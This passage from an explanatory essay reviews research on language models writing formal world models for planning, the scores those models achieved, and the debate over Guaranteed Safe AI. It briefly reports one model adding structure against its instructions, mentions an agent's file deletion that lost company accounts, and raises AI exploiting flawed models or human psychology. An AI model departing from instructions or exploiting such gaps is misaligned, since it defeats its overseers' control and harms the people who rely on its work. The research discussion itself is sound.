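| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the language models' main error was adding structure, because precision was lower than coverage for all of them. The clearest case is Claude Opus 5. In a game with two possible bids, it added other bid amounts against its instructions and produced a formal model with 101 states. A planner using this model would consider strategies that don't exist in the game. But the other four language models had low coverage, and their precision was at most eight points lower. By this measure, they also left out or changed much of the reference.

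A low score doesn't prove that a model is wrong. Two people could describe the same game differently, for example by treating a simultaneous choice as one step or two, and the score would penalise the difference. Agreement with the reference varied more between games than between language models, with mean scores from 0.10 to 0.63. Djaffal and colleagues think that when all five language models depart from the reference on the same game, the game probably has several reasonable formalisations. In the toy environments, three hand-written models that passed every other check scored only 0.68 to 0.78. A looser comparison, which counts matching features instead of aligning the two structures, raised the five language models' average scores on the same games to between 0.52 and 0.82.

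The score of 0.366 therefore doesn't mean that the language models got about a third of each game right. The results show that a formal model can pass every mechanical check and still describe a different decision from the one intended. An automated checklist of required content didn't detect this either, since all 135 attempts passed it.

The open-ended situations are more like the file server, and the errors there were of the opposite kind. Only 104 of 135 attempts were mechanically valid. Four of the five language models had high precision, between 0.77 and 0.86, but coverage of only 0.21 to 0.38, so they mostly left things out. These figures aren't comparable with those for the games, because the references were lists of criteria instead of complete hand-written models. But if language models tend to omit parts of open-ended situations, they are likely to produce the kind of gap that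 led to the loss of the company's accounts. Added structure can be dangerous too, because an invented command that restores deleted folders would make every deletion look reversible.

The wording of the request also affected the result. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous, unsupported complaint about a manager. When the description mentioned India, the formal model Llama wrote let the robot go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. When the description used a label referring to Native Americans in the United States, the process was a chain of 16 states. Each version was sampled only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. On the games, even identical requests gave varying results, and all three attempts matched the reference in only four of the 45 combinations of language model and game.

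The study doesn't show how much these differences would matter in practice, because Djaffal and colleagues didn't run a planner on the generated models. They also haven't yet had people review the models.

### Planning through a program

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, ran a planner. In their system, a language model reads the rules of a small environment in plain language and writes a program that computes the next state. The system accepts the program if it has the right format and runs on a set of test cases without breaking declared invariants (conditions that must always hold). A second language model can also review the program.

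The planning test used a simulated software project in which shipping features adds technical debt, and debt leads to bugs. At each of 12 steps, the planner tried every sequence of three actions in its world model and carried out the best action in the true environment. The final score was the number of features shipped minus the number of bugs and half the debt.

| How the agent chose its actions | Score | Planning time |
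|---|---|---|
| Looking three steps ahead with the verified program | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Looking three steps ahead with the true environment | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| A simple heuristic without a world model | 5.0 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Random actions (average of five runs) | 3.8 | not reported |
| Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the program achieved the same score as planning with the true environment because the program computed every transition correctly. Planning with the language model's own predictions did worse than acting at random, even though the model had the same rules.

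Three features of the test make that last result hard to interpret. When the language model's reply wasn't a readable state, the system treated it as a prediction that nothing would change. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore mixes wrong predictions with formatting failures, though they argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on the proportion of each. The planner also looked only two steps ahead with the language model because its predictions were slow. The third feature is that the language model was small, with 7 billion parameters. WebDreamer's gains on real websites show that planning through a language model's predictions can help, so the score of zero is weak evidence against the practice in general.

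The evidence on accuracy is stronger. Across three small environments, the programs computed all 24 rollouts of 20 steps each exactly, while the language model, predicting directly, got none fully right. A correct program makes no errors that could build up over a rollout. It is also fast enough for exhaustive search, running about 15,000 steps a second, while the language model took three seconds per step.

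These advantages depend on having the right rules. When the language model had to infer the rules from records of random actions alone, its programs gave the right answer in 43% of test cases, and larger language models did no better. Random actions rarely built up enough debt to reveal how debt causes bugs. In a separate test with 108 candidate rules, choosing informative actions identified the right rule in all five trials, while random actions failed in two. Likewise, an agent on the file server could learn more from a few well-chosen commands on a test copy than from years of routine records.

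The programs also became less accurate as the number of interacting rules grew. With four rules, they were right in every test case, but accuracy fell to 53% with eight rules, 25% with 12 and 15% with 16. More capable language models can probably handle more rules, and splitting a large formal model into parts may help, but the copy of company software described earlier had more than 4,000 business rules.

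A "verified" program here is one that runs and keeps the declared invariants on the test cases, but it may still not follow the rules correctly. With a weaker language model, the system accepted every program, although none handled all the cases correctly. Comparing several programs written by the language model is a useful further check. Across 30 programs, disagreement with the majority identified every error without a false alarm. This comparison would miss a mistake shared by most of the programs, such as the same misreading of an ambiguous rule.

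### The dispute over open-ended situations

A formal model suits the parts of the file server that follow fixed rules, such as copying, deleting and disk space. It is harder to model the people who depend on the files. A language model that predicts in free text can mention that the accountant will need the folder in March, even if the prompt doesn't ask about her. A planner that uses a formal model can account for her needs only if someone has included them in the model. One way to combine the two is to ask a language model what could go wrong with an approved plan, add each plausible answer to the formal model, and check the plan again. The list of answers may still be incomplete.

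Inspection also has limits. An administrator can read ten rules and notice that one is missing, but few people would find an invented bid among 101 states. If the model is wrong, faster search increases the risk of model exploitation.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending that framework, describes two critiques as the most substantive: a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson. One commenter on the post called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build pessimistic models that are both sound and useful. The commenter welcomed monitoring but argued that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee holds only while the world fits the model, and monitoring is there to detect when it no longer does.

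A comment on the same post raised a harder objection, asking how anyone would write a sound pessimistic model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work the framework would cover if it applies only to tasks that software can formally verify. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing possible behaviours, which avoids the need for accuracy, but a list long enough to be safe may rule out almost every useful action, as with the disappearing archive copies.

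Martinez Suñe argues that the specification may allow a certain probability of harm, so the framework does not have to guarantee, as some critics think it does, that complex software will never fail in the physical world. This makes the goal more realistic, but the probability still comes from the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI could have an accurate model implicit in its behaviour that nobody can write down in a form people can audit, which weakens this last argument.

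The two sides come closest to agreeing on narrow applications. In the discussion of the post, a commenter who considered most of the programme immature still thought that AI could help make software more secure. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar early targets, such as computers that provably cannot be logged in to without the right credentials. On the file server, the equivalent would be a deletion command that provably cannot run until it has compared the folder, byte by byte, with copies on two other machines. The proof would need a model of the file systems but not of the accountant. The comparison would detect the shortcut that looked like a copy, but not an erasure rule that later removed both copies.
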